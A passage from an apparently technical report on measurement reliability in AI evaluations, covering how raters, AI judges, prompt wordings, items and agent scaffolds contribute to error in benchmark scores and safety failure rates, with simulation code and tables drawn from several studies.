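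Repeating the same measurement usually improves reliability least. In Kishore's simulated data, one AI rater with one wording of the instructions gave a ranking reliability of 0.74, and five repeats raised it to 0.78. Using two raters, each with two wordings, gave 0.88 with only four scores per request. Agreement between the repeats was about 0.93, so an evaluator who checked only that agreement would have thought one rater with one wording was excellent.

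These projections treat the ten families as a sample. If they are the complete list of hazards that matter, C's average strength across them is part of what the evaluation should measure, so the 0.049 counts as signal instead of error. Ranking reliability is then 0.98 with the original design, and adding items can raise it towards 1.

### Comparing two AI models and meeting a permitted rate

Testing whether AI model A fails less often than B requires a different design from testing whether A fails less often than the permitted rate. To compare A with B, both models should answer the same items and have the same raters. One rater is nearly as good as three (0.90 against 0.91 in the table above), provided the rater doesn't favour either model, so adding families is more useful than adding raters.

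The permitted rate is a fixed number, so comparing A with it does not cancel the effects of raters and items. A may pass only because the raters are lenient or the prompts happen to be easy. This design needs a set of prompts that represents the uses the rule is meant to cover, and either a broad sample of raters or raters whose strictness the evaluators have checked against known answers.

Comparing results from separate evaluations has the same problem. If one company tests A and another tests B, each with its own prompts and raters, the standard error of the difference in the example rises from 0.34 to 0.76. A reliable ranking within each company's report is very weak evidence of how A and B compare.

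A safety threshold in force in China since November 2025 shows how the requirements can miss the largest error. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard from China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration, requires at least 90% of an AI model's outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a bank of at least 2,000. They check the answers by hand and with technical means such as keywords and classifiers, and the pass rate must reach 90% on each check.

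A thousand questions make the item error small, but the test method sets no minimum number of human raters. Suppose raters vary as much as in the invented evaluation, and an AI model's failure rate averaged over all raters would be exactly 10%. A single rater one standard deviation stricter than average would find about 14% of its answers unsafe, and a rater one standard deviation more lenient than average would find about 6% unsafe. The AI model would fail with the stricter rater and pass with the more lenient one, and adding another thousand questions would not change either result.

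If a regulator specified the three raters in the invented evaluation, absolute reliability would rise from 0.69 to 0.79, but the permitted rate would then be defined by those three raters' judgments.

MLCommons, a non-profit that publishes AI benchmarks, mixes both kinds of claim in the grades for its AILuminate safety benchmark. "Good" means a system gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as a reference system, and "Poor" means it gives more than three times as many. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the reference consists of the best-performing public open-source language models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. When failures are rare, a strict rater multiplies the tested system's and the reference's violation rates by nearly the same factor, so the grades hardly change.

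The top grade, "Excellent", requires fewer than 0.1% violating responses, regardless of how the reference system performs. A strict rater could easily double an AI model's measured rate from 0.08% to 0.16%, and the model would no longer qualify. A rater who wrongly labels one safe response in a thousand as unsafe would give even a model with no violations a rate of about 0.1%. The official test has 12,000 private prompts, so a model must have fewer than 12 violations. An evaluation with 200 items could not show that a model meets this threshold, because even zero failures in 200 independent trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

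### Simulating failure rates

Both reliability formulas apply to average log-odds, or more exactly to average hidden scores, which nobody observes, whereas rules are usually written as percentages. Converting the average log-odds into a percentage at the end would give the wrong answer, for the same reason that an intercept of −3 corresponds to 4.7% while the expected failure rate is 15.6%. Simulation avoids this error by generating whole evaluations.

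For one AI model, the program draws new families, items and raters from the fitted distributions. For each judgement, it adds up the log-odds, converts the total to a probability and draws a pass or fail. It then records the failure rate. Because only one AI model is involved, one draw per family can cover both the family effect and the AI model × family effect, and one draw per item can cover both item effects.

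```r
one_run <- function(a, families = 10, per_family = 20, raters = 3) {
  family <- rep(rnorm(families, 0, sqrt(1.00 + 0.49)), each = per_family)
  item   <- rnorm(families * per_family, 0, sqrt(2.25 + 1.00))
  rater  <- rnorm(raters, 0, sqrt(0.36))
  eta    <- outer(-3 + a + family + item, rater, "+")
  mean(rbinom(length(eta), 1, plogis(eta)))
}
rates <- replicate(10000, one_run(a = -0.68))
mean(rates < 0.10)     # how often this AI model meets a 10% limit
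```

An AI model with a deviation of −0.68 has a long-run failure rate of 10%. The standard deviation of its measured failure rate is approximately 3.6 percentage points, so most results would lie between about 5% and 18%. Treating the 600 judgements as independent would give a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If 12 raters shared the same number of judgements across 20 families, the standard deviation would fall to about 2.5 points.

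In this example, an AI model of average safety has a long-run rate of 14.7%, above a 10% limit, but it would still score below 10% in about one evaluation in seven. A regulator who wants fewer false passes can require a measured rate lower than the limit and use the simulation to work out how much lower it has to be.

Reliability is somewhat lower for failure rates than for log-odds. By the same approximation, the original design has a ranking reliability of about 0.86 and an absolute reliability of about 0.65, compared with 0.91 and 0.69 for log-odds. Reliability drops because pass/fail labels carry less information than hidden scores would, and because a strict rater adds more percentage points to an unsafe AI model's failure rate than to a safe one's, so shared effects no longer cancel exactly.

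### When AI judges rank AI models differently

The invented evaluation assumes that no rater favours any AI model. If the rater × AI model variance were 0.16 instead of zero, ranking reliability with a single rater could not exceed 0.64/(0.64 + 0.16) = 0.80, even with unlimited items and families. This term contains no *I*, so only more raters can reduce it.

In a study published in September 2026, Anand used about 350,000 judgements to measure how low this limit is in practice. The study covered 42 systems (14 AI models with three prompt configurations each), and nine AI judges scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The items came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, which are all benchmarks of open-ended prompts. A fourth set, scored on a slightly different group of systems, contained items that Anand had selected because systems scored very differently on them.

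The table gives the highest ranking reliability one judge can reach with unlimited items, and how many judges are needed to reach 0.80 with 30 items and three runs. The population of judges is either the six current ones or all nine, including the three that few evaluators would choose.

| Item set | Limit, six judges | Judges needed | Limit, nine judges | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 5 | 0.600 | 25 |
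| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 3 | 0.706 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 1 | 0.792 | 2 |
| Selected items | 0.929 | 1 | 0.746 | 2 |

With current judges, one judge is enough to reach 0.80 on two of the four sets. Algebra shows that a limit exists, but its value depends on the judges, the items and the systems. For MT-Bench, the 95% interval with six judges is 0.68 to 0.87, which is too wide to determine whether one current judge could reach 0.80. The number of items needed grows without bound as the target approaches the limit.

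The scoring method mattered more than the number of judges. The figures in the table come from one general set of instructions. When Anand switched MT-Bench to its own instructions, with a scale from 1 to 10 and reference answers for some categories, the limit rose from 0.623 to 0.798 among the eight judges that completed both versions. The number of judges needed for 0.80 fell from 18 to 3, but one judge still could not reach 0.80 with any number of items. In a fit to all the data collected with MT-Bench's own instructions, the limit was 0.804 and one judge could reach 0.80 with 860 items, so a tiny change in the estimated limit can determine whether a target is possible. It would be sensible for safety evaluators to try a better rubric before paying for more judges, although this result comes from a single benchmark.

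In a smaller experiment, four judges chose the better of two answers, one from the system under test and one from a fixed baseline. The limit rose to 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1.000. Evidently, judges can disagree about an answer's score and still agree about which answer is better. They also favoured the answer shown first. An answer won 8.6 percentage points more often in first position than in second, so evaluators have to run each comparison in both orders.

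This method can support a claim that model A is safer than model B, but not a claim that either model's rate of dangerous answers is within a permitted limit, because the better of two answers may still be dangerous.

Anand also calculated the smallest score difference detectable with one judge. For MT-Bench, with its usual 80 items, this was 0.54 points. All 17 MT-Bench improvements recovered from published papers were smaller, with a median of 0.17. The 0.54 threshold is too strict for papers that claim only that one particular judge prefers their system. If the judge is treated as fixed, the published variances imply a detectable difference of roughly 0.26, still above the median improvement.

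The reliability figures also overstate how reliably similar systems can be ranked, because they describe a group that ranges from 2024 systems to the strongest AI models available to the study. For two systems next to each other in the true top ten, about 0.01 points apart, one judge would put them in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time. Developers choosing between similar release candidates face close comparisons like this far more often than comparisons across such a wide range.

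### Projecting from a small pilot

A common objection to these projections is that they rely on uncertain variance estimates. A small pilot run to plan a large evaluation gives poor estimates of the variances, so the projected reliabilities are imprecise even when they are reported to two decimal places.

For the invented evaluation, the objection is much more serious for absolute reliability than for ranking reliability. Even if the evaluators could observe the effects directly, with 12 AI models the AI model variance could be anywhere from 0.32 to 1.84. Ranking reliability would then be between 0.84 and 0.97, which is a usable range. With three raters, the rater variance could be anywhere from 0.10 to 14, which would put absolute reliability anywhere from 0.76 down to 0.12. A pilot with three raters therefore cannot show whether the full evaluation could support a threshold.

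Messing argues that a small pilot is enough to decide which change to a design would help most. In 1,000 simulated studies with the standard settings, the projections identified the best change every time. On real data, a pilot led to the same broad recommendation as a study eight times larger. The claim is plausible because choosing between more raters and more items only requires knowing which error is larger. These results don't show that the projected reliability is accurate, and Messing recommends using the method as a diagnostic rather than a mechanical rule.

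In Messing's test on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, allocating the budget by projections from a 30-item pilot roughly halved the error at larger budgets, compared with using the whole budget for new items. This result is less convincing than it looks because the pool held only 200 items. At those budgets, the items-only approach had used them all and could not improve further, while the pilot-based one went on to add new prompt wordings.

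*Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, provides a rare check of reliability on a second sample. Ranking reliability was 0.769 in the new sample of 78 candidates, compared with 0.773 originally, while absolute reliability fell substantially, to 0.533. This is one study in another field, but we would expect this pattern from the number of levels.

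Evaluators can at least show the uncertainty in their projections. Hardy and colleagues calculate reliability separately for every draw from their Bayesian fit, so each projected design comes with an interval. This approach also works for failure rates if each simulated evaluation uses a different draw of the variances. Evaluators can also report the detectable difference, which does not depend on the variance between AI models. In Anand's data, the interval for the detectable difference was about 7% either side of the estimate, while the interval for the variance between systems was wider than 100%.

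A pilot for a threshold claim should spread its judgements over more raters. Thirty raters who each judge 20 responses provide as many judgements as three who each judge 200, but far more information about how much raters differ.

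## Results on items, AI models and agent scaffolds

Three of the studies already mentioned show how large these variances are on real capability and agent benchmarks. These benchmarks usually use an answer key or an automatic check to mark responses as pass or fail, so the equations have no rater term.

### Variation in 29,923 agent runs

Hardy and colleagues published the most detailed decomposition in October 2026. Their data come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public evaluation platform developed by researchers at Princeton University. Its agent tasks take many steps to complete. Examples include reproducing the results of a scientific paper from its code (CORE-Bench Hard) and changing a simulated customer's flights under an airline's rules (τ-bench Airline). Each of the 29,923 runs is one AI model's attempt at one task through one scaffold, and is scored as solved or not solved.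 The runs cover 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks, 54 AI models and 13 scaffolds. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and at minimal reasoning effort counts as two AI models.

The equation gives the log-odds of solving a task, so a positive deviation means a higher chance of solving it. The table shows each term's standard deviation from the Bayesian fit. It also shows each term's share of the latent variance in a single run, estimated with both the Bayesian fit and lme4's Laplace approximation.

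| Term | Levels | Standard deviation (Bayesian) | Share (Bayesian) | Share (Laplace) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task within benchmark | 1,117 | 2.41 | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| Benchmark | 9 | 2.45 | 29.9% | 25.9% |
| Latent residual | – | 1.81 | 16.8% | 23.6% |
| Task × scaffold | 2,394 | 1.03 | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| Task × AI model | 18,856 | 0.88 | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Scaffold | 13 | 0.79 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| AI model | 54 | 0.78 | 3.2% | 3.3% |
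| Benchmark × scaffold | 21 | 0.69 | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| Benchmark × AI model × scaffold | 287 | 0.55 | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Benchmark × AI model | 182 | 0.52 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| AI model × scaffold | 209 | 0.36 | 0.8% | 0.9% |

The roughly 3% of variation due to AI models still matters in practice. With every effect at its average, the success rate is 12%. An AI model one standard deviation better than average raises the rate to 24%, while a task one standard deviation easier than average raises it to 61%.

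The AI models' 3% share also depends on pooling nine benchmarks of very different difficulty, which adds a large variance between benchmarks to the total. In separate Bayesian fits for each benchmark, the AI models' share ranged from 0.9% on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites, to 14.2% on SWE-bench Verified Mini, which uses real software bugs.

Hardy and colleagues checked the Laplace shares by refitting the equation, leaving out one AI model or one combination of benchmark and scaffold each time. On average across the refits, tasks accounted for about 33% of the variation, benchmarks 26%, the latent residual 24% and AI models 3%. The AI models' share stayed between 2.6% and 4.4%, so no single AI model or scaffold is responsible for the pattern.

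But every refit used the same estimation method. The residual's share stayed between 22.6% and 26.7% across the refits, while it is 16.8% in the Bayesian fit. Most of this gap probably comes from the task × AI model term. That term has only 1.6 runs per level, and the Laplace approximation tends to underestimate a variance when there are so few. The Bayesian estimate of this variance is 0.77, and the Laplace share implies only about 0.06. Losing that much variance would shrink the other components by about a fifth, according to the rescaling approximation for omitted terms. The task variance differs by about that much, at about 5.8 in the Bayesian fit and 4.6 in the Laplace fit. The latent residual is fixed at 3.29, so its share rises when the other components shrink.

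Scaffolds vary about as much as AI models in overall quality, although the estimate for scaffolds is very imprecise. The interactions are more informative. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that task × scaffold variance exceeds task × AI model variance. Changing the scaffold can therefore change which tasks an agent solves even if its overall score stays the same. They do not claim to know the effect of replacing one scaffold with another, because most scaffolds ran on only one benchmark and many were built for it.

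### Ranking AI models and ranking complete systems

A company buying a finished agent needs a ranking of AI model and scaffold pairs. If a scaffold suits one AI model better than others, that advantage is part of what the company is buying. A researcher who wants to know which AI model is best in general has to count the same advantage as error. Hardy and colleagues calculated ranking reliability for both purposes, as well as the limit on reliability for ranking AI models if each benchmark had unlimited tasks of the same kind.

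| Benchmark | AI models | Tasks | Reliability for AI models | With unlimited tasks | Reliability for fixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 34 | 45 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |
| SciCode | 17 | 65 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.975 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 19 | 102 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.987 |
| τ-bench Airline | 23 | 50 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 24 | 50 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.993 |
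| USACO | 13 | 307 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.994 |
| GAIA | 21 | 165 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| AssistantBench | 18 | 33 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.935 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 13 | 300 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |

Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability for AI models by at most 0.097, with the largest gain on τ-bench Airline. On Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, the gain would be 0.005.

Adding scaffolds would raise reliability much more. The reliabilities for AI models match what the reliability formula gives for a ranking based on a single scaffold. With the published variance shares for GAIA, the formula gives a reliability of about 0.34 for one scaffold and about 0.51 for an average over two. An evaluator who can afford another 165 GAIA runs per AI model should therefore run the same tasks with a second scaffold.

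Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree on the order of the AI models if both used the same tasks. This inter-scaffold reliability was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (95% interval 0.631 to 0.947) and 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web (0.004 to 0.577). The Online-Mind2Web estimate is so uncertain that the benchmark gives little evidence about which AI model is best in general, but this does not show that the scaffolds really disagree.

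Some of the other figures rest on very little data. USACO, a set of programming contest problems, has two scaffolds and 13 AI models but only 14 model-scaffold pairs, so just one model ran with both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two did. The priors strongly influence how these fits divide the variation between the AI model and its compatibility with a scaffold.

The high reliabilities for pairs are also partly due to the priors, because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds and differences between scaffolds raise the reliability for pairs. For AssistantBench, which tests agents on finding information on the web, the Bayesian fit attributes 18% of the variance to scaffolds and the Laplace fit attributes none. The Laplace estimates imply a reliability of about 0.82 for pairs, instead of 0.935. That is still far above the 0.182 for AI models.

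A good benchmark can have low reliability for AI models when the models are similarly capable, as the recent ones on the leaderboard are. A wider range of models would give higher reliability on the same tasks. Low absolute reliability is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to apply a threshold. On several benchmarks, absolute reliability stayed near zero even as adding tasks made the ranking more reliable, and Hardy and colleagues conclude that none of the nine benchmarks can support reliable absolute scores.

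Combining benchmarks makes the ranking of AI models more reliable. With the same total number of tasks, the projected reliability is about 0.44 if all the tasks come from one benchmark and 0.75 if they come from all nine. About 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for roughly $8,100, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set of runs. The pooled reliability depends heavily on CORE-Bench Hard, particularly on the runs with its own scaffold, which separate the AI models most clearly. Removing that benchmark reduced the pooled reliability more than removing any other.

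Hardy and colleagues checked their estimated ranking against results on four other agent benchmarks, after removing any closely related benchmark from their own data. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau averaged 0.79 for the mixed model's ranking and 0.46 for a ranking by simple average scores. The mixed model did better on all four benchmarks, but each comparison involved only 6 to 20 AI models, and all four intervals for the difference included zero.

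### Five estimators, five sets of shares

Hardy and colleagues also estimated the shares with three other methods: a linear mixed model, its Bayesian version and a method based on distances between outcomes. The table shows the results for all nine benchmarks together and for SciCode, a benchmark of research programming problems.

| Method | Task, all nine | AI model, all nine | Task × AI model, all nine | Item, SciCode | Item × AI model, SciCode | Residual, SciCode |
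|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mixed model | 25.2% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 23.5% | 13.0% | 58.4% |
| Bayesian linear | 23.4% | 2.5% | 4.3% | 23.2% | 12.3% | 55.3% |
| Laplace logistic | 32.8% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 76.6% | 1.2% | 15.0% |
| Bayesian logistic | 29.7% | 3.2% | 4.0% | 71.8% | 3.5% | 10.5% |
| Distance-based | 11.7% | 1.5% | 24.0% | 20.9% | 50.9% | – |

The share for AI models is small with every method, but the item share for SciCode varies from 0.24 in the linear mixed model to 0.72 in the Bayesian logistic fit and 0.77 in the Laplace one.

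These numbers differ mainly because the linear fits divide the variance of the recorded zeros and ones, while the logistic fits divide the variance of the hidden scores. Every AI model solved fewer than 10% of the SciCode tasks. When successes are this rare, most of the variance in the recorded outcomes looks like chance.

Hardy and colleagues say that linear analyses of pass/fail benchmarks understate the share of variation due to named sources such as items, but this is true only for variation in the hidden scores.

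The logistic shares for SciCode should also be read with caution. They imply a standard deviation between items of more than 4 in log-odds, so an item one standard deviation easier than another would have over 50 times the odds of success. Because there are so few successes, that estimate depends heavily on the assumption that item difficulties are normally distributed.

The choice of scale also changes the reliability of the SciCode ranking. Putting the linear estimates into the reliability formula gives about 0.43, compared with 0.811 for log-odds. For CORE-Bench Hard the figures are 0.73 and 0.841, and for GAIA both are about 0.32. Leaderboards rank AI models by percentages, so the 0.43 figure better indicates how far a reader can trust the published SciCode order.

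The distance-based method compares pairs of runs and divides the total difference into between-group and within-group parts. Within individual benchmarks, it assigned 40% to 57% of the variation to task × AI model interactions, compared with about 2% to 12% in the Bayesian logistic fits.

Hardy and colleagues treat the distance-based figures as an upper bound for two reasons. First, distances can pick up irregular patterns, such as an AI model doing unusually well on a particular cluster of tasks, which the researchers say the additive equations can miss. Second, the method has no separate residual in these fits, so unexplained variation is counted in the named interactions.

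The missing residual is the more convincing reason. The distance between two pass/fail outcomes is either 0 or 1, and both equal their own squares. The distances therefore contain the same information as the squared deviations in an ordinary analysis of variance and can't reveal further patterns.

Chance alone can produce a large interaction with this method. The 29,923 pooled runs cover 18,856 combinations of task and AI model, and a combination with one run has no variation within it. If every outcome were a coin toss, grouping the runs by combination would still appear to explain about 63% of the variation. Hardy and colleagues rescale the shares to add up to 100%, which changes the figure but does not remove the chance variation. The true interaction is therefore probably well below the distance-based estimate.

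### Items and prompt wordings on MMLU

Items also account for most of the variance in Messing's analysis of MMLU, which used 200 questions and four wordings of the instructions. In a linear mixed model, differences between questions in the same category accounted for 72.2% of the variance in the average score, and differences between categories for another 7.7%. The item × AI model interaction contributed 10.5% and the choice of AI model 6.7%. The three terms involving prompt wording together contributed only 2.7%, and average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the wordings.

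A logistic fit gave similar results, with items accounting for 71.4% of the variation and the prompt terms for 6.1%. The choice between a linear and a logistic fit matters much less here than on SciCode, because accuracy of about 85% is less extreme than SciCode's success rate of below 10%, and because the items differ enough to account for most of the variation on either scale.

The small prompt share depends on which wordings Messing included. Messing left out one wording that caused answers to be cut off, and including it would have raised the prompt share to 70%. A single outlier can change a variance this much when the variance is estimated from four or five levels. For example, if a fifth wording had scored 75%, the variance between wordings would have been roughly 30 to 60 times as large.

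Leaving out the faulty wording was reasonable, because Messing wants to measure how sensitive the results are to equivalent instructions. But the 2.7% then applies only to wordings that someone has already checked. An evaluator who uses one unchecked wording also risks choosing a faulty one. Reading a few complete responses would probably reveal the mistake, but adding more questions would not.

### Equal averages with different spread

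NIST's example uses two reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection, "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies", both with average scores of about 83%. Performance varied more from question to question on "Penguins in a Table" and more between repeated attempts at the same question on "Formal Fallacies".

Suppose, as an extreme case, that an AI model takes two tests of 100 questions. On test A it always answers the same 83 questions correctly and the other 17 incorrectly. On test B it has an 83% chance of answering each question correctly. With one attempt per question, both tests have an expected score of 83% and a standard error of 3.8 percentage points when the score is used to estimate performance on new questions.

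Ten attempts per question would reduce the standard error on test B to 1.2 points. On test A it would stay at 3.8, because repeating a question would always give the same answer. More questions would reduce the error on both tests.

NIST also estimated the difficulty of questions in the GPQA-Diamond science benchmark for 22 AI models. Chemistry questions were particularly hard, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates. A large item variance therefore does not mean that the items that are hard for AI models are also hard for people. Evaluators who want a balanced set of easy and difficult items should estimate difficulty from AI models' responses rather than rely on the writers' labels.

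### Why the item shares are not comparable

The item shares of 30% on the agent leaderboard and 72% on MMLU describe different quantities, so they do not show that items matter more than twice as much on MMLU.

| Study | What counts as an item | Random effects | What the variance describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy and colleagues | An agent task within one of nine benchmarks | Tasks, benchmarks, AI models, scaffolds and their interactions | The hidden score of a single run |
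| Messing, MMLU | A multiple-choice question | Questions, prompt wordings and interactions | The average score over many questions |
| NIST | A benchmark question | Questions | Results between questions and within the same question |

Averaging can change which components are largest. Suppose one AI model with one scaffold attempts the 1,117 agent tasks, spread evenly over the nine benchmarks. By the Bayesian estimates, tasks account for about 30% of the variance in a single run but 0.3% of the error in the AI model's average log-odds. Benchmarks contribute about 43% of that error and the scaffold about 40%. Messing's 72% was calculated after dividing the item variance by the number of questions, so items would exceed prompt wordings by even more for a single answer.

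The shares for AI models are no easier to compare. Hardy and colleagues treat AI models as random effects, so their 3% is an estimate of how much AI models like these vary in general. Messing treats both AI models and temperature settings as fixed effects, so the 6.7% describes only the AI models in that study.

Messing's framework also counts a change of scaffold as a change of prompt wording, because a scaffold sets the system prompt and the tools. The MMLU analysis varied only the wording of the instructions, so the small share of variation it attributes to prompts is not evidence about scaffolds. On the agent leaderboard, scaffold differences and their interactions are large enough to change which AI model ranks first.

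## Results on raters and prompt families in safety evaluations

Most safety benchmarks have no answer key, so their failure rates depend on the raters as well as on the AI models and prompts. The most detailed published estimates of the raters' contribution come from Messing's analysis of AI judges on AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark.

### Three AI judges on AILuminate

Each of the 141 items in Messing's analysis pairs one of 36 prompts with a response from one of four AI models: Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. Three AI judges labelled each response safe or unsafe. The full design had five wordings of the judging instructions and eight repeats of each judgement. About 94% of the labels were "safe", and most disagreement was about the few borderline cases.

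Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Differences between items in the same hazard category accounted for 20.8%, item × judge interactions for 16.7% and wording × judge interactions for 12.4%. Wording effects common to all three judges accounted for less than 0.5%.

The three terms that involve judges add up to 73%. When Messing left out one judge at a time, the total stayed between 68% and 83%, so no single judge is responsible for the pattern. But three judges are too few to show how much AI judges vary in general.

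These percentages divide the variance of an average over 141 items, in which disagreements about particular items mostly cancel out. In a single judgement, the item × judge variance is about 54 times the variance in judges' strictness, which accounts for at most 1.3% of the total. A developer who wants to know why one response failed should therefore look at disagreements about that response. Strictness matters more to anyone who relies on the overall failure rate, because adding items does not reduce the variance from strictness.

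The published shares also imply how large each error would be in a smaller design. In the table below, variances are scaled so that the average in the full design has a total variance of 100.

| Component | 5 wordings, 3 judges | 3 wordings, 3 judges | 1 wording, 1 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8 | 43.8 | 131.4 |
| Item within category | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| Item × judge | 16.7 | 16.7 | 50.1 |
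| Wording × judge | 12.4 | 20.7 | 186.0 |
| Sum of these four | 93.7 | 102.0 | 388.3 |

Using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each would multiply the standard error by √(102.0/388.3) = 0.51, which agrees with Messing's projection of a 49% reduction at nine times the cost. The full design costs 120 times as much as the smallest one and reduces the error by only a further 5%. On a fixed budget, replacing some items with extra judges would lower the standard error by 9%.

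The last column is the most relevant to ordinary practice, because many evaluators use one judge with one set of instructions. In that column, the largest source of error is the wording × judge interaction. The figure for wording alone is under 0.5% because no wording made all three judges stricter or more lenient together, but wording can still affect the results of an evaluator who uses one judge.

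Because the fit is linear, some of the 16.7% attributed to item × judge interaction may also be ordinary strictness. A judge who is equally strict on every item in log-odds still adds more percentage points to the failure rate of a borderline item than to that of an item that rarely fails, and a linear mixed model treats this difference as interaction.

The four AI models also have no separate term, since they are part of the items. If a judge is lenient towards one AI model, this leniency appears as item × judge variance on about 35 items. The projection treats those 35 deviations as independent, so they average out in its calculation, but a shared leniency would not average out.

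### Rewording one judge's instructions

Zhang's experiment shows how much the wording of a judge's instructions could affect an evaluation that relies on a single judge. Claude Sonnet 4-6 used 12 different wordings to label six AI models' responses to the 400 items of HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. DeepSeek V3's failure rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the wording, while GPT-4.1's ranged from 3.2% to 5.2%. Most of the variation came from rephrasing instructions of the same kind, which alone changed the rates by up to 20.1 percentage points.

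This result is compatible with Messing's, because with only one judge the wording effect cannot be separated from the wording × judge interaction, which Messing found to be large.

Zhang reports ranges rather than variance components, but the published failure rates allow a rough estimate of the components in log-odds. MiniMax M2 is excluded because one of its rates was zero, which has no finite log-odds. For five of the AI models, the variance is 0.53 between AI models, 0.19 between wordings and 0.04 for the interaction, which includes noise. With these variances, an AI model that fails 12% of the time under an average wording would fail 17% of the time if the wording were one standard deviation stricter and 8% if it were one standard deviation more lenient.

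The rankings changed less than the rates because the interaction was small. Kendall's tau between the rankings from two wordings averaged 0.89. DeepSeek V3 almost always ranked as the least safe AI model and MiniMax M2 as the safest. GLM-5 and Sonnet were close enough that their order depended on the wording in 84% of Zhang's resampled data sets.

Zhang's results by hazard category make the headline range less alarming for many evaluations:

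| Category | Items | Average failure rate | Range across wordings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 17.5% | 39.6 |
| Misinformation | 65 | 7.3% | 5.4 |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 5.5% | 4.3 |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 15.0% | 3.5 |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.4% | 3.1 |
| General harm | 22 | 0.8% | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0% | 0.0 |

Averaged over the six AI models, the strictest wording gave a failure rate 11.9 points higher than the most lenient. Copyright makes up a quarter of the items, so its range of 39.6 points can account for 9.9 of those points. On the other 300 items, wording can have changed the average rate by at most about 3.5 points. Judges have good reason to disagree about whether a paraphrase of a copyrighted text is harmful. An evaluator who tests only for weapons or cybercrime can probably worry less about wording, although the ranges for individual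 AI models may be wider than these averages.

### Strictness and disagreement among AI judges

In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing AI models and judges on the same safety scores. In their tool, an AI auditor plays the user, the AI model under test replies, and an AI judge grades the conversation for severity. They used eight Norwegian scenarios and ran every combination ten times. Half of the tested models were copies altered to remove their tendency to refuse.

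The reported partial η² was 0.52 for the tested AI model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. Partial η² is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation, so each value has a different denominator and the three add up to more than 1. As shares of one total, they come to roughly 39%, 14% and 12%, with 36% unexplained.

The judge figure partly reflects the inclusion of weak judges. The smallest one missed 44% of the cases GPT-5 rated severe. When Gautam and colleagues added GPT-5 as an auditor and a judge, partial η² fell to 0.18 for judges and rose to 0.39 for auditors. Auditors write the user's messages, so changing the auditor also changes the prompts. The study found that changing the auditor affects comparisons between AI models more than changing the judge does, because judges mostly disagreed about the overall level.

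Judges also disagreed about particular AI models in other data. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five AI models both took and judged MindEval, a benchmark of simulated therapy sessions. The scores run from 1 to 5 and cover empathy, safety and clinical appropriateness. A two-way analysis of the published averages gives a variance of 0.50 between AI models, 0.13 between judges and 0.18 for the interaction between model and judge. With one judge, the reliability of the ranking would be at most 0.50/(0.50 + 0.18) = 0.74.

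Some of that interaction comes from judges using the scale differently. Qwen's average scores for the five AI models ranged from 3.26 to 4.04, while Gemini's ranged from 1.69 to 4.72. Four of the five judges still put the AI models in the same order, so the 0.74 probably overstates the risk of a wrong ranking.

Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges. One judge scores the first scenario, another scores the next, and so on, so that every judge has equal weight in every AI model's average. On MT-Bench, with five judgements per scenario, a single judge disagreed with the full panel about the best AI model in 51% of simulated evaluations. Rotation reduced this to 20% with the same number of judgements. It corrects for differences in average strictness among the judges, but not for any bias that the whole panel shares.

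AI raters can share a large part of their error. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, asked 16 AI models to rate transcripts of mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. The choice of AI model and prompting strategy reliably accounted for only 15% of the variation in the errors, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Lesson quality is harder to judge than many safety questions, but the result is a reason not to treat agreement within a panel as accuracy.

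A judge's strictness can also change when its developer releases an update. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 AI judges on student essays, and differences in strictness made up 16.7% of the total variance. All five comparisons between versions of a judge found a shift in strictness, of up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. On a second set of essays, the AI judges' average scores spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, whereas two trained people differed by about 1%. The results may differ for safety labels, but an evaluator who tracks failure rates over several years should have the judge score some old responses again after each update.

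### Checking a judge against people or known answers

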